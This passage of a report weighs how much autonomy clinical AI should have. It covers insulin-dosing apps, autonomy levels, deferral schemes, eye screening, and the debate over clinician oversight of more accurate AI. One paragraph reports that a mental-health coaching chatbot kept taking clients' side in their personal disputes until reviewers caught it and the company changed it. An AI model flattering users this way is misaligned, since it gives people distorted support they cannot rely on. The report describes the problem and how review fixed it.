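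The FDA summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The company instead relied on UpDoc's similarity to an older device, on software documentation and on tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The nearest clinical evidence is a randomized trial of 32 adults, reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023). Sharif Vakili, who co-wrote the paper, is now UpDoc's chief executive. The trial compared usual care with an earlier system, which ran on a smart speaker and adjusted long-acting insulin under a protocol that the patient's clinician had selected.

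After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients whose doses the system adjusted had their glucose under control, compared with four of the 16 in usual care. Patients using the system had an average of 7.3 dose changes, and those in usual care had 1.6. The software followed published guidelines, so it probably helped by changing doses more often rather than by applying knowledge the doctors lacked. Patients in both groups saw a clinician only 1.3 times on average during the trial, which gave doctors few chances to change a dose.

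The safety results are encouraging but weak. Patients using the dosing system had 11 mild episodes of low glucose, compared with 10 in usual care, and nobody had a severe one. But only 16 patients used the system, so even if one in six such patients would have a severe episode, there was about a 5% chance that none would occur in the trial. These patients were also unusually diligent, reporting data on an average of 50 of 56 days. Patients who forget to check in benefit less, and those who report readings carelessly could get the wrong dose.

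The limits a doctor sets must also fall within wider limits that she doesn't control. UpDoc has an agreed plan for future changes, which lets the company update the highest dose a clinician can set and the default glucose target. FDA doesn't require a new submission for changes within the plan. The company must test the changes, keep the dosing logic deterministic and notify users.

A newer app gives the clinician even less to set. In September 2026, DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announced an app that also recommends insulin doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the company, clinicians don't have to configure the initial insulin settings or approve each change. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* calls it a prescription app, so a clinician still decides who gets it.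 Once it is prescribed, the manufacturer's rules determine much of what UpDoc leaves to the doctor.

### Five levels of autonomy

A doctor sets UpDoc's limits but doesn't approve its doses, so calling it simply "supervised" or "autonomous" would be misleading. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels that allow for cases like this. The descriptions below are simplified, and the examples apply the definitions to systems discussed in this report.

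| Level | Name | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Presents information | A program that summarises a patient's record |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends what to do | AI Consult's comments on a clinical officer's notes in Kenya |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise | A drafted reply to a patient's portal message |
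| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Acts within fixed limits without approval of each case | UpDoc's dose changes |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adapts what it does | A hypothetical program that chooses a patient's diabetes drugs and revises its own targets |

AI Consult is at A1 because the clinical officer has to turn its advice into a prescription or a test herself. Drafted portal messages are at A2 because the software prepares the whole action and the doctor only has to press send. UpDoc is at A3 because the patient receives a new dose even if no clinician has looked at that day's readings.

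The step from A2 to A3 reverses what happens when a clinician does nothing. At A2, the patient doesn't receive a drafted message until a doctor looks at it, so an overworked clinic would build up a backlog. At A3, the patient receives the new dose even if the doctor is too busy to look at UpDoc's portal, so the clinic could be giving treatment that nobody has checked. Both can harm patients, though a backlog is much easier to notice.

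Approval at A2 has to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. The simulation with planted errors suggests that many approvals of drafted messages probably don't meet this standard in practice. If a doctor approves drafts without reading them, the arrangement is nominally A2 but protects patients little better than A3. It could even protect them less if the hospital believes that doctors are checking and so skips the monitoring it would have set up for an A3 system.

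Liu and Liu classify each combination of task and action, so one product can have several levels. UpDoc can change a dose by itself within the doctor's limits, but it can't raise the maximum dose the doctor chose. In the trial of the earlier system, clinicians changed the protocol for four of the 16 patients, usually to alter the target or the maximum dose. UpDoc (2026) says its platform can also trigger follow-up tests and record what it did. A hospital would need to decide separately how much freedom the software has over each of these actions.

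*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks as the critical transition. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* made a similar distinction without being prompted. One nurse welcomed the idea of software that coordinates the next steps but still wanted to know what it had done.

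For each delegated action, Liu and Liu want hospitals to record what the AI may do and under what conditions, as they do for nurses. They also want a written case that links this authority to evidence from the place where the AI is used. If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital should withhold the action, move it down a level or suspend it. They say greater autonomy is optional, so a system that works well at A1 doesn't have to progress to A3.

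The scheme is a proposal, and nobody yet knows how consistently different people would apply it. They might disagree about UpDoc, for example. The patient injects the insulin and can refuse to, so some might argue that the app only gives advice and belongs at A1. This seems wrong, because few patients can judge whether a dose is right. But a patient who has adjusted her own insulin for 20 years might be a better check on the app than a clinician who glances at its portal.

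### How deferral works

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases and passes the rest to a clinician. This could work well if the AI and the clinician are good at different cases and the deferral rule can distinguish those cases.

The best-known example is CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It is a separate program that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. To set it up, a hospital collects old cases and records the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis for each one. CoDoC uses these records, without needing the scans, to learn at which scores the AI was more reliable than the clinician and at which it was less reliable.

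Suppose that in the old cases the AI was more reliable than clinicians when its score was below 0.2 or above 0.9, and less reliable in between. A new scan with a score of 0.05 gets the AI's answer, "no cancer". A scan with a score of 0.5 goes to a clinician, who reads it in the usual way.

On past cases from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual system of two readers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing more cancers. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms with only three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These results came from replaying decisions that clinicians had already made, so they can't show how well radiologists would perform if the software sent them only the difficult cases.

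The invented figures below show how deferral can beat both clinicians and AI. There are 10,000 cases, and the AI keeps 6,000 of them.

| Who decides | Errors in the 6,000 cases the AI keeps | Errors in the 4,000 cases it passes on | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60 (1%) | 480 (12%) | 540 |
| Clinicians alone | 280 (4.7%) | 320 (8%) | 600 |
| Deferral | 60 (1%) | 320 (8%) | 380 |

This is complementarity, and it doesn't require anyone to notice an AI error. The supervising clinician from the earlier example corrects half of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. If she reviewed all 10,000 of this AI's outputs, about 554 errors would remain, slightly more than if the AI worked alone. Deferral leaves fewer errors and gives clinicians 6,000 fewer cases to read.

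But this benefit depends on the AI's error rate on the cases it keeps, assumed here to be 1%. If the rate is actually 6%, the AI makes 360 errors on those cases instead of 60, and the total rises to 680, more than the 600 errors clinicians would make if they handled every case. Dividing the work reduces errors only if the AI's rate is below 4.7%, the clinicians' own error rate on the same cases.

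The AI may be confidently wrong about a case unlike its training data, such as the child's scan in the earlier example. A rule based on the AI's score then won't send that case to a clinician. The clinicians wouldn't notice the error either, because the 4,000 cases they review would look the same as before.

The hospital can detect a rise in the AI's error rate by checking a random sample of the cases the AI handles alone. In a sample of 300, it would expect three errors if the error rate is 1% and 18 if it is 6%. If the hospital investigated whenever it found ten or more errors, it would almost always detect a rise to 6% and almost never raise a false alarm. The hospital must be able to find out the right answers for the sampled cases, but checking them would take only 5% of the effort of reviewing all 6,000.

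The example assumes that clinicians' error rate on the 4,000 cases stays at 8% when they no longer see the other 6,000. They might do better because they have more time for each case. But they might also tire more quickly and, after a few years without ordinary cases, lose some of their sense of what a healthy scan looks like.

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that the AI decide some cases by itself and support the clinician on the others. But if the AI defers to the clinician on the cases it is least sure about, its advice will be least reliable on the cases she sees. A clinician who has learned to trust the AI on easy cases could be misled on hard ones, so a hospital should test whether she does better on deferred cases with the AI's advice or without it.

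### Systems that act before anyone reviews them

Deferral still sends many patients' cases to a clinician. In screening for diabetic eye disease, software can produce every result without one. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

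In the trial behind the authorisation (Abràmoff et al., 2018), the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, those rates would mean 84 false alarms and 13 missed cases. Specialists examine only the patients the software refers, so they would correct the false alarms, but nobody would examine the 13 missed patients unless they came back for another test or their sight got worse.

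The mental-health coach that Scult and colleagues describe also sends messages to people without a clinician reading them first. It held 352,649 conversations over ten months. While the coach prepares a reply, the safety model assesses the client's message. Clinicians designed the procedure that the software follows when the model finds a serious risk, such as active suicidal thoughts. The software pauses the conversation, shows details of a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

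Clinicians review some of the conversations later. Another language model scores every conversation, and reviewers concentrate on those with safety alerts, low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of the rest. When reviewers noticed that the coach kept taking clients' side in personal disputes, the company reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could draw on, and the coach's scores for this problem improved. The review probably came too late for the clients whose conversations revealed the problem, but it may have helped later clients.

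Reviewers confirmed low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues say that this captures "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but that depends on how many conversations the software flags. If it flags a share f of them, and problems are four times as common among those, the share of all problems in the flagged group is:

share of problems flagged = 4f / (1 + 3f)

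If the software flags 5% of conversations, those conversations contain only 17% of the problems. It would have to flag 20% to include half of them. Scult and colleagues don't report what share of conversations the software flags, so we can't tell how many of the problems the process misses.

The random sample can reveal problems that the software doesn't flag, but it may miss rare ones. A failure that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 would affect about 350 of these conversations. If clinicians read 1,000 chosen at random, they would have a 37% chance of seeing no examples of the failure.

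Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing everything isn't feasible at this scale and that reviewers' attention would lapse. The concern about attention fits the evidence on how often clinicians miss errors, but the argument about scale is less convincing for review after replies are sent. If each conversation took five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 29,000 hours, or a little over an hour for each of the more than 25,000 clinicians in the company's network. Having clinicians approve each reply before it is sent would be harder, since a client who writes at 2 a.m. would have to wait until a clinician was available.

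Three of the five authors work for the company that runs the coach, and a fourth advises it. Their report has no comparison group, and its main evidence of benefit is a language model's judgement that clients sounded more hopeful or motivated by the end of a conversation. The report is a useful description of how flagged review works, but it doesn't show that the coach is safe or improves anyone's mental health.

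In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that delegates prescription renewals for people with chronic conditions to software from the company Doctronic. The launch terms covered about 190 common medicines and excluded controlled drugs. They required physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software could renew prescriptions in that class without their review.

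Starting with close review and relaxing it later is sensible, but 250 cases are too few to reveal rare errors. Even if the physicians found no mistakes, the true error rate could easily be 1%, or 100 wrong renewals in every 10,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the mistakes are. Renewing a skin cream that a patient no longer needs wastes a little money, while renewing a drug that a patient's failing kidneys can't clear could put the patient in hospital.

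Guardrailed AMIE, a version of the diagnostic chatbot from the Boston study, keeps the physician's approval but delays it (Vedadi et al., 2025). The AI asks the patient about her symptoms but may not give her a diagnosis or individualized advice. It then writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message. A physician reviews and edits these later, and the patient receives advice only after the physician approves it.

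A simulation with actors as patients compared guardrailed AMIE with physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked under the same restrictions. The AI took better histories and wrote better summaries and plans for the supervising physician. The clinicians weren't used to taking a history without being allowed to give advice, so their weaker results may be due more to the unusual workflow than to their ability.

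The advice is at A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, although nobody approves the AI's questions before the patient sees them. This arrangement takes less of a physician's time than the live supervision in the Boston study. However, a patient with signs of a heart attack can't wait until the evening for a physician to read her summary, so the AI has to recognise emergencies without help. Delayed approval is therefore safest for patients whose condition is unlikely to change before a physician reads the summary.

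### Which decisions can be left to the AI?

*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* points out that existing governance frameworks don't clearly define how oversight should change as AI becomes more autonomous. The examples above suggest four things to consider.

The division of work depends partly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* contrasts drafting a set of orders for a clinician with placing them automatically, and recommends human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* applies similar reasoning to kidney care. Software could monitor laboratory results and identify missing tests by itself, while riskier actions would need a clinician's confirmation or be referred directly to the clinician.

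The risk of delegating a treatment decision to an AI depends on the limits placed on the AI as well as the type of treatment. Insulin can kill, but an app that can add only 2 units at a time, and must reduce the dose after a low glucose reading, is much less dangerous than one that can choose any dose. Limits can make mistakes smaller and easier to reverse, so a hospital may be able to delegate part of a task even if it wouldn't delegate all of it.

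The AI's error rate matters too, and it should be measured on the cases the AI will decide alone. In the routing example, the AI's overall error rate of 5.4% would be a poor guide to its performance on the 6,000 cases that no clinician sees. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, describes nonbinding AMA guidance from October 2026 under which "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and can change as performance does. That leaves more room for delegation than the policies the AMA adopted in June, which stated that AI should not be an autonomous decision-maker.

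A low error rate is less reassuring if nobody would notice the errors. If UpDoc sets an insulin dose too high, the patient's next glucose reading may well reveal it, but if eye-screening software misses a damaged retina, the patient may notice nothing for a year. Even if both systems made the same number of equally harmful mistakes, UpDoc would need less supervision because each morning's glucose reading gives it a chance to correct the dose. For eye screening, the hospital has to create its own check, such as having specialists read a sample of the photographs that the software cleared.

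Whether the patient could otherwise see a clinician also matters. Eye-screening software that misses 13 of 100 cases is worse than a specialist who misses five, but better than no screening, which misses all 100. The alternative matters in the insulin trial too, because patients in usual care rarely had their doses changed.

People can misuse this argument to excuse poor care. In the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, physician Rajiva Gupta argues that India should increase AI's autonomy gradually, but warns against AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. A village with no eye specialist may be better off with the software this year. But if the government then decides the village doesn't need a specialist, the 87 patients whose disease the software finds will have nobody to treat them.

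Clinicians and developers broadly agree about which tasks to delegate to AI, at least in intensive care. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) surveyed 19 data scientists using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then answer again. They also interviewed 25 physicians and 36 nurses. The table shows the data scientists' views after three rounds.

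| Task | Preferred role for AI | Agreement on the role | Said AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | Works without human input, while people deal with faults | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting care | Could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | Could work alone, but people make it more reliable | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing | Helps people, who are always needed | 90.1% | 92% |
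| Diagnosis | Helps people, who are always needed | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | No significant help | 90.1% | 0% |

The clinicians mostly agreed. They were happy to hand over monitoring if the AI was reliable enough that nurses didn't have to watch the software as well as the patient, which would add to their work. They wanted the final say on prescribing and diagnosis, and one resident thought letting AI start a treatment by itself would be too dangerous. UpDoc doesn't quite do that, because it adjusts a drug that a doctor has already prescribed.

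Diagnosis caused the most disagreement. Nearly half the data scientists thought AI shouldn't be used for it, partly because of bias and partly because they feared it would undermine doctors' sense of identity. None of the clinicians shared this fear about identity. They accepted AI's help with diagnosis as long as they kept the final decision, and were more concerned that software would treat every patient the same way.

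The exact percentages deserve little weight. The paper reports that 19 experts took part and none dropped out, but it also gives one expert as 9.1% of the group, which implies 11 people. If so, eight of the 11 agreed on monitoring, barely above the 70% that the researchers required. Some experts may also have conformed after seeing the group's answers. Every data scientist opposed AI that interacts with patients, which UpDoc, the mental-health coach and AMIE now do. The survey is evidence of what these experts considered acceptable at the time, not of which arrangement is safest.

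Bienefeld and colleagues turn their findings into a flowchart for hospitals. If an AI is unreliable and clinicians can't interpret its outputs, the hospital shouldn't hold them accountable for its results, and may have to do without it. If the AI is nearly perfect and raises no ethical or social objections, the flowchart recommends letting it work alone. They argue that this can be safer even when clinicians can't understand or control the AI, because people can't correct errors they can't recognize.

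## Should a clinician stay in charge when the AI is more accurate?

Bienefeld and colleagues would let a nearly perfect AI work alone. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued for a much lower bar in their *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They would require the AI to do consistently better than doctors. They think AI already equals or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.

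More controversially, they argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a clinician correcting the AI will probably make its performance worse. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians lose practice. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, they conclude that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

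Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report the main evidence for each task.

| Task | Test | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 159 simulated consultations with AMIE | 97% rated favourably on drawing out the patient's complaint | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Complex cases given to OpenAI's o3 | Right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases |
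| Choosing tests | 56 difficult cases given to a Microsoft system | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | Worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet |
| Treatment | The same AMIE consultations | Appropriate in 90% | 37% |
| Chronic disease | Voice-based insulin trial | Median of 15 days to the best dose | More than 56 days |

The four make an exception for radiology, where they think physicians and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably outperformed physicians. They also concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that in a few recent studies physicians did as well as AI or better, for instance on cases with atypical features. Language models can still behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail, and robots can't perform surgery or deliver babies by themselves.

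Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and in OpenAI. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that even Curai keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, though the law may leave it little choice. These financial interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it, and the AMA has an interest on the other side.

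### Do the test results carry over to patients?

Only the insulin trial in the table treated real patients, and it is a poor example of AI replacing a doctor's judgement because the software followed a protocol that a clinician had selected. The other tests used actors or case records, and some put physicians at a disadvantage by making them work without colleagues or the internet, which few doctors do in practice.

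Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that patients can give an AI the right facts. He pointed to an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople prompted it than when it received clinical vignettes. In a reply that Wachter published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were describing somebody else's invented case. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of their life but told the AI about a "bad headache", which a real patient presumably wouldn't do.

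This is a good objection to the study, but real patients leave things out too. A man who thinks he has heartburn may not mention that his arm aches. An AI can ask about other symptoms, and AMIE asked questions better than physicians did, but its patients were actors who had learned their roles.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite better evidence from Zeltzer and colleagues, who studied 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made her own. The AI's recommendations were better overall. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses what appears to be the same study and reports that of 111 inferior recommendations, 71 came from physicians and 40 from the AI.

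An AI can collect its own facts and still do well, at least in virtual urgent care for simple complaints, most of them respiratory or urinary. The physicians had access to the AI's advice but may not have read it. They also had something to add, since the physician did better in 40 cases. A system that could tell those cases from the other 71 would have beaten both the AI and the physicians.

### Does a clinician make a better AI worse?

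In an interview with Southwick (2026), published as *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. The error formula gives the same result for the clinician from the earlier example, who corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the AI would make 10 errors. She would fix five and add about 300. To reduce the total number of errors, she would have to spoil fewer than one in 2,000 correct outputs.

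However, none of the AIs in the table is close to 99.9% accurate. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases, far more than the physicians did, but it was still wrong in 40%. Suppose a physician who is right in 15.9% of such cases reviews its answers, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She would correct at most 15.9% of its errors. If she did, she would improve overall accuracy as long as she changed fewer than about one in ten of its correct answers to wrong ones. Errors on hard cases probably aren't independent, so that limit would be lower in practice. But an AI can be much more accurate than doctors and still be wrong often enough for some doctors to improve its answers.

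The general rule about people and AI comes largely from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, whose averages can't be used to predict what happens in a particular clinic. Emanuel and colleagues implicitly accept this when they treat radiology separately. A hospital that wants to remove clinician review from a task such as prescription renewals needs evidence about that task.

They also apply the rule to humans "in (or on) the loop". That goes beyond the evidence, because a person made the final decision in nearly all the systems in the meta-analysis. We can learn very little from those experiments about a doctor who watches an AI and steps in only when something looks badly wrong.

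The evidence from chess is more mixed than their comparison suggests. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no unaided human has beaten an unaided computer since 2005. But Medical Economics reports that AI alone had surpassed the best teams of humans and computers only by 2017. For some years, then, computers were apparently better than people, and the best teams were better still. Medicine could go through a similar period, though it might be short because AI is improving fast. Chess players also both have the same information, whereas a doctor may know things about a patient that the AI doesn't.

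The four authors are also stricter with some old studies than with others. epocrates reports that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cite the first GPT-4 trial on diagnosis, in which physicians with GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone. This is partly fair, because a newer model should beat doctors if an old one did, and may succeed even where an old one failed. But the physicians' low score with GPT-4 is weak evidence of how doctors would do with a better arrangement. When Everett and colleagues gave physicians a tailored version of GPT-4 and showed them how to use it, the physicians came much closer to GPT-4's own score.

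Better arrangements also don't have to let a clinician make every final decision. In the earlier example, deferral left fewer errors than either the AI alone or a clinician who reviewed every output. The *JAMA* argument is therefore a good case against routine review of a very accurate AI, but a much weaker case against involving clinicians at all.

### Better decisions and better health

Another problem, raised in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, is that most studies that favour AI measure processes, such as whether it chose the right test, rather than what happens to patients. Hospitals spent decades improving processes that were easy to measure, and often found that patients were no better off. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved diagnoses and treatment plans on paper but did not detectably reduce treatment failures.

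Ranji is right that the studies don't show AI-only care to be better for patients. But Emanuel could cite the same trial, because the Kenyan clinicians often didn't fully follow the AI's sound advice. Perhaps patients would have done better with the AI alone, but the trial didn't test that.

*AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (The Blaze, 2026), written by an internist, calls for double-blind, placebo-controlled trials with hard clinical end points. A trial can't use a placebo for a doctor, but requiring hard end points is reasonable. Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics, and he told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment holds such studies back. That is plausible, but it is a better argument for permitting careful trials than for widespread use.

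Both supporters and opponents of clinician supervision need evidence. No randomised trial has shown that patients do better when a clinician must approve a highly accurate AI's decisions. If nobody knows whether the AI is safer with or without supervision, the usual reason for keeping supervision is caution, which is a good reason only if supervision itself does little harm.

### What else do doctors do?

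John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, criticised the essay's methods, according to TecnoAndroid, pointing out that many of the studies were simulations and that not all of them supported the conclusion. Emanuel answered that ChatGPT was less than four years old and that the prediction concerned the next four years. This is a fair answer to complaints about old models, but testing newer models in simulations would not resolve Whyte's objection.

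Whyte also told Axios that medicine is an art and that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. He doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an emergency department to leave them to a language model. Most people probably wouldn't, but they need somebody to take blood and perhaps open an artery, which the essay in *JAMA* doesn't propose to automate. A patient who wants her blood pressure tablets adjusted is a better test of whether a clinician should stay in charge, and Whyte's example doesn't address her case. The AMA's new framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as duties that remain with physicians while individual tasks change.

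Wachter agrees with Emanuel and his co-authors that AI given a curated set of facts will often make better decisions than doctors, that doctors sometimes get in the way, and that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy cases by itself. But he thinks they overlook the work doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, such as telling a patient that she is dying. He calls this oversight the doorman fallacy. People expected automatic doors to make doormen redundant, but doormen also take in parcels and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them.

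Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone. They say doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions receive drugs considered inappropriate for their age. They also compare supervised AI to cars with automatic safety features, which they say kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

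These figures show that ordinary care could be much better, but not that AI would avoid the same mistakes. The 12 million figure is also less certain than it sounds, since Emanuel told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients. The Waymo example can support either side. KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026) reports that Wachter draws a lesson from it about building trust in steps.

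The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. A doctor can tell a patient that he is dying without having the power to overrule the AI that diagnosed him. If doctors matter because of work like this, a hospital could keep them for it and let the AI make the decisions it makes better. Anyone defending the doctor's final say needs to explain why doctors should decide even when the AI is more accurate.

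### Does someone have to answer for each decision?

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, though they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases. In their *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary, quoted at length in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they say the clinician owns the risk of acting under uncertainty and answers for the result. They add that this ownership is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out.

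They also think a clinician's stake in the outcome changes how she decides. One who will answer for it weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and one who expects to see the patient again thinks about preserving the relationship. But the change isn't always for the better, since a doctor who fears blame may order a biopsy mainly to protect herself.

Much of what hospitals call supervision doesn't meet the condition that the clinician must still reason about the decision. A doctor who approves 40 drafted messages before lunch has signed off on 40 decisions without reasoning about most of them. In an interview excerpted in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays the legal scholar Michelle Mello's question of whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop if the AI was right the last 20 times and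 the physician gets the blame when it goes wrong. It seems unfair if the physician had no realistic chance of noticing the error. In that case, her signature gives the patient someone to blame but doesn't make the decision any more considered.

Accountability requires that someone can explain to a harmed patient what happened and has the power to stop it happening again. If UpDoc raises an insulin dose too far, that could be the doctor who set the limits or the company that wrote the software. If an eye-screening program misses a damaged retina, it could be the clinic that chose the program. None of them has to review every case, and a clinic is in a better position than a single doctor to fix a fault that affects thousands of patients. So every decision needs a responsible person or institution, but not necessarily a person who approves it. (Who is liable in law is a separate question.)

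### Treatment and the patient's values

Parsons and Rodman have a stronger case on treatment. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that no answer is simply correct. Trials also tend to leave out people with several illnesses or difficult lives, so a doctor often has good reason to depart from the guidelines.

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives the example of a 75-year-old with kidney disease, a history of bleeding in the gut and a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. The patient's doctor, Parker, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. Guidelines don't settle which option is better. The patient is stable and worried about taking blood thinners again after bad experiences with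 them.

Accuracy can't settle it either. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient has a 4% chance of serious harm from the clot without the drug. The drug lowers that to 1% but brings a 6% chance of a serious bleed. A patient who considers both harms equally bad should refuse the drug, since the combined risk is 7% with it and 4% without it. A patient who considers the clot's harm three times as bad should take it, because the weighted total is 9 with the drug and 12 without it. An AI could estimate all three probabilities perfectly and still recommend the wrong treatment if it didn't account for how bad the patient considers each harm.

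Medical choices should be guided by the patient's values rather than the doctor's. Doctors don't always ask about those values, and an AI could. Some patients will need a person to help them work out what they want, especially when they are frightened or confused, so a conversation with a clinician seems worth the time before a risky treatment. Having a clinician approve each result of an eye-screening program seems much less useful for this purpose. The relevant value judgment in screening is how many false alarms to accept for each case found, and people can make it once, in advance, with patients involved.

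### What should she do when the AI disagrees?

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three common answers. Deference means Dr Parker follows the AI because it has the better record or draws on more expert knowledge. Overruling means she has the last word, as many official guidelines require. The "rule of disagreement", proposed by Kempt and Nagel, means she asks another physician.

They find fault with all of these. Deference ignores what Dr Parker learned by seeing and talking to the patient. Guidelines that let her overrule the AI "when necessary" don't explain when it is necessary, and overruling a machine can do great harm. At Alton Towers, a British theme park, five people were seriously injured on a rollercoaster after a human overrode its computerised safety system. A second physician takes time to find, which a patient with a clot may not have, and may propose yet another treatment. Asking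 for a second opinion only after a disagreement also misses cases where doctor and AI agree on a wrong answer.

Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to ask why they disagree with the AI. The doctor and the AI may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different risks. A disagreement can be useful because it reveals an uncertainty that might have gone unnoticed. For example, Dr Parker might decide on a short course of the blood thinner, which neither she nor PE-TER had first suggested. Pozzi and colleagues reject a single standard procedure for all disagreements.

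This is sensible advice for the case they chose, but they stipulate that PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians, so the example doesn't show what Dr Parker should do if the AI is clearly better. They also regard many claims that AI outperforms doctors as inflated, a view that is harder to maintain after the results of 2026. And a compromise isn't always safe, or even possible. If the patient needs the full dose, a short course is still a mistake, though a smaller one, and there is no middle option when a heart sound is either normal or abnormal.

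Their distinction is still helpful when the AI is more accurate, because a rule that always gives Dr Parker the last word treats different kinds of disagreement alike. If she has information that PE-TER lacks, she should enter it and see whether the recommendation changes, or overrule the AI if she can't enter it. If both have the same information and PE-TER has the better record on similar patients, she should usually follow its recommendation, however confident she feels. If the disagreement is over which risk matters more, she should ask the patient.

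### Do patients want a human to decide?

Patients might want a human to decide even if the human makes more mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues claim that patients may accept AI more readily when a person can overrule it, citing Lennartz and colleagues (2021), who surveyed patients at a single centre. That survey was done before ChatGPT, so few of those patients could have had much experience talking to a capable AI. Cavalier and colleagues' survey is more recent, but it covered the wording of messages, not who should choose a treatment.

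Surveys of this kind also tend not to mention any downside to involving a doctor. Almost anyone would want a doctor to check an AI's decision if there were no downside. A more informative survey would tell people that the AI makes fewer errors alone, or that they can have its answer today but must wait three months for a doctor's, and then ask them to choose. Offering real patients the choice and seeing what they do would be even better.

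Even a large majority in favour of human decisions wouldn't justify imposing them on everyone. Because patients bear the risk to their own bodies, those who want a doctor to decide have a strong claim to one, as do those who prefer the more accurate AI to decide. Preferences therefore support a right to ask for a clinician and to be told honestly how the clinician and the AI compare. Emanuel himself expects the public to be less forgiving of a death caused by a machine than of one caused by a human, which gives hospitals a practical reason to hand over decisions slowly.

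### Trust and care

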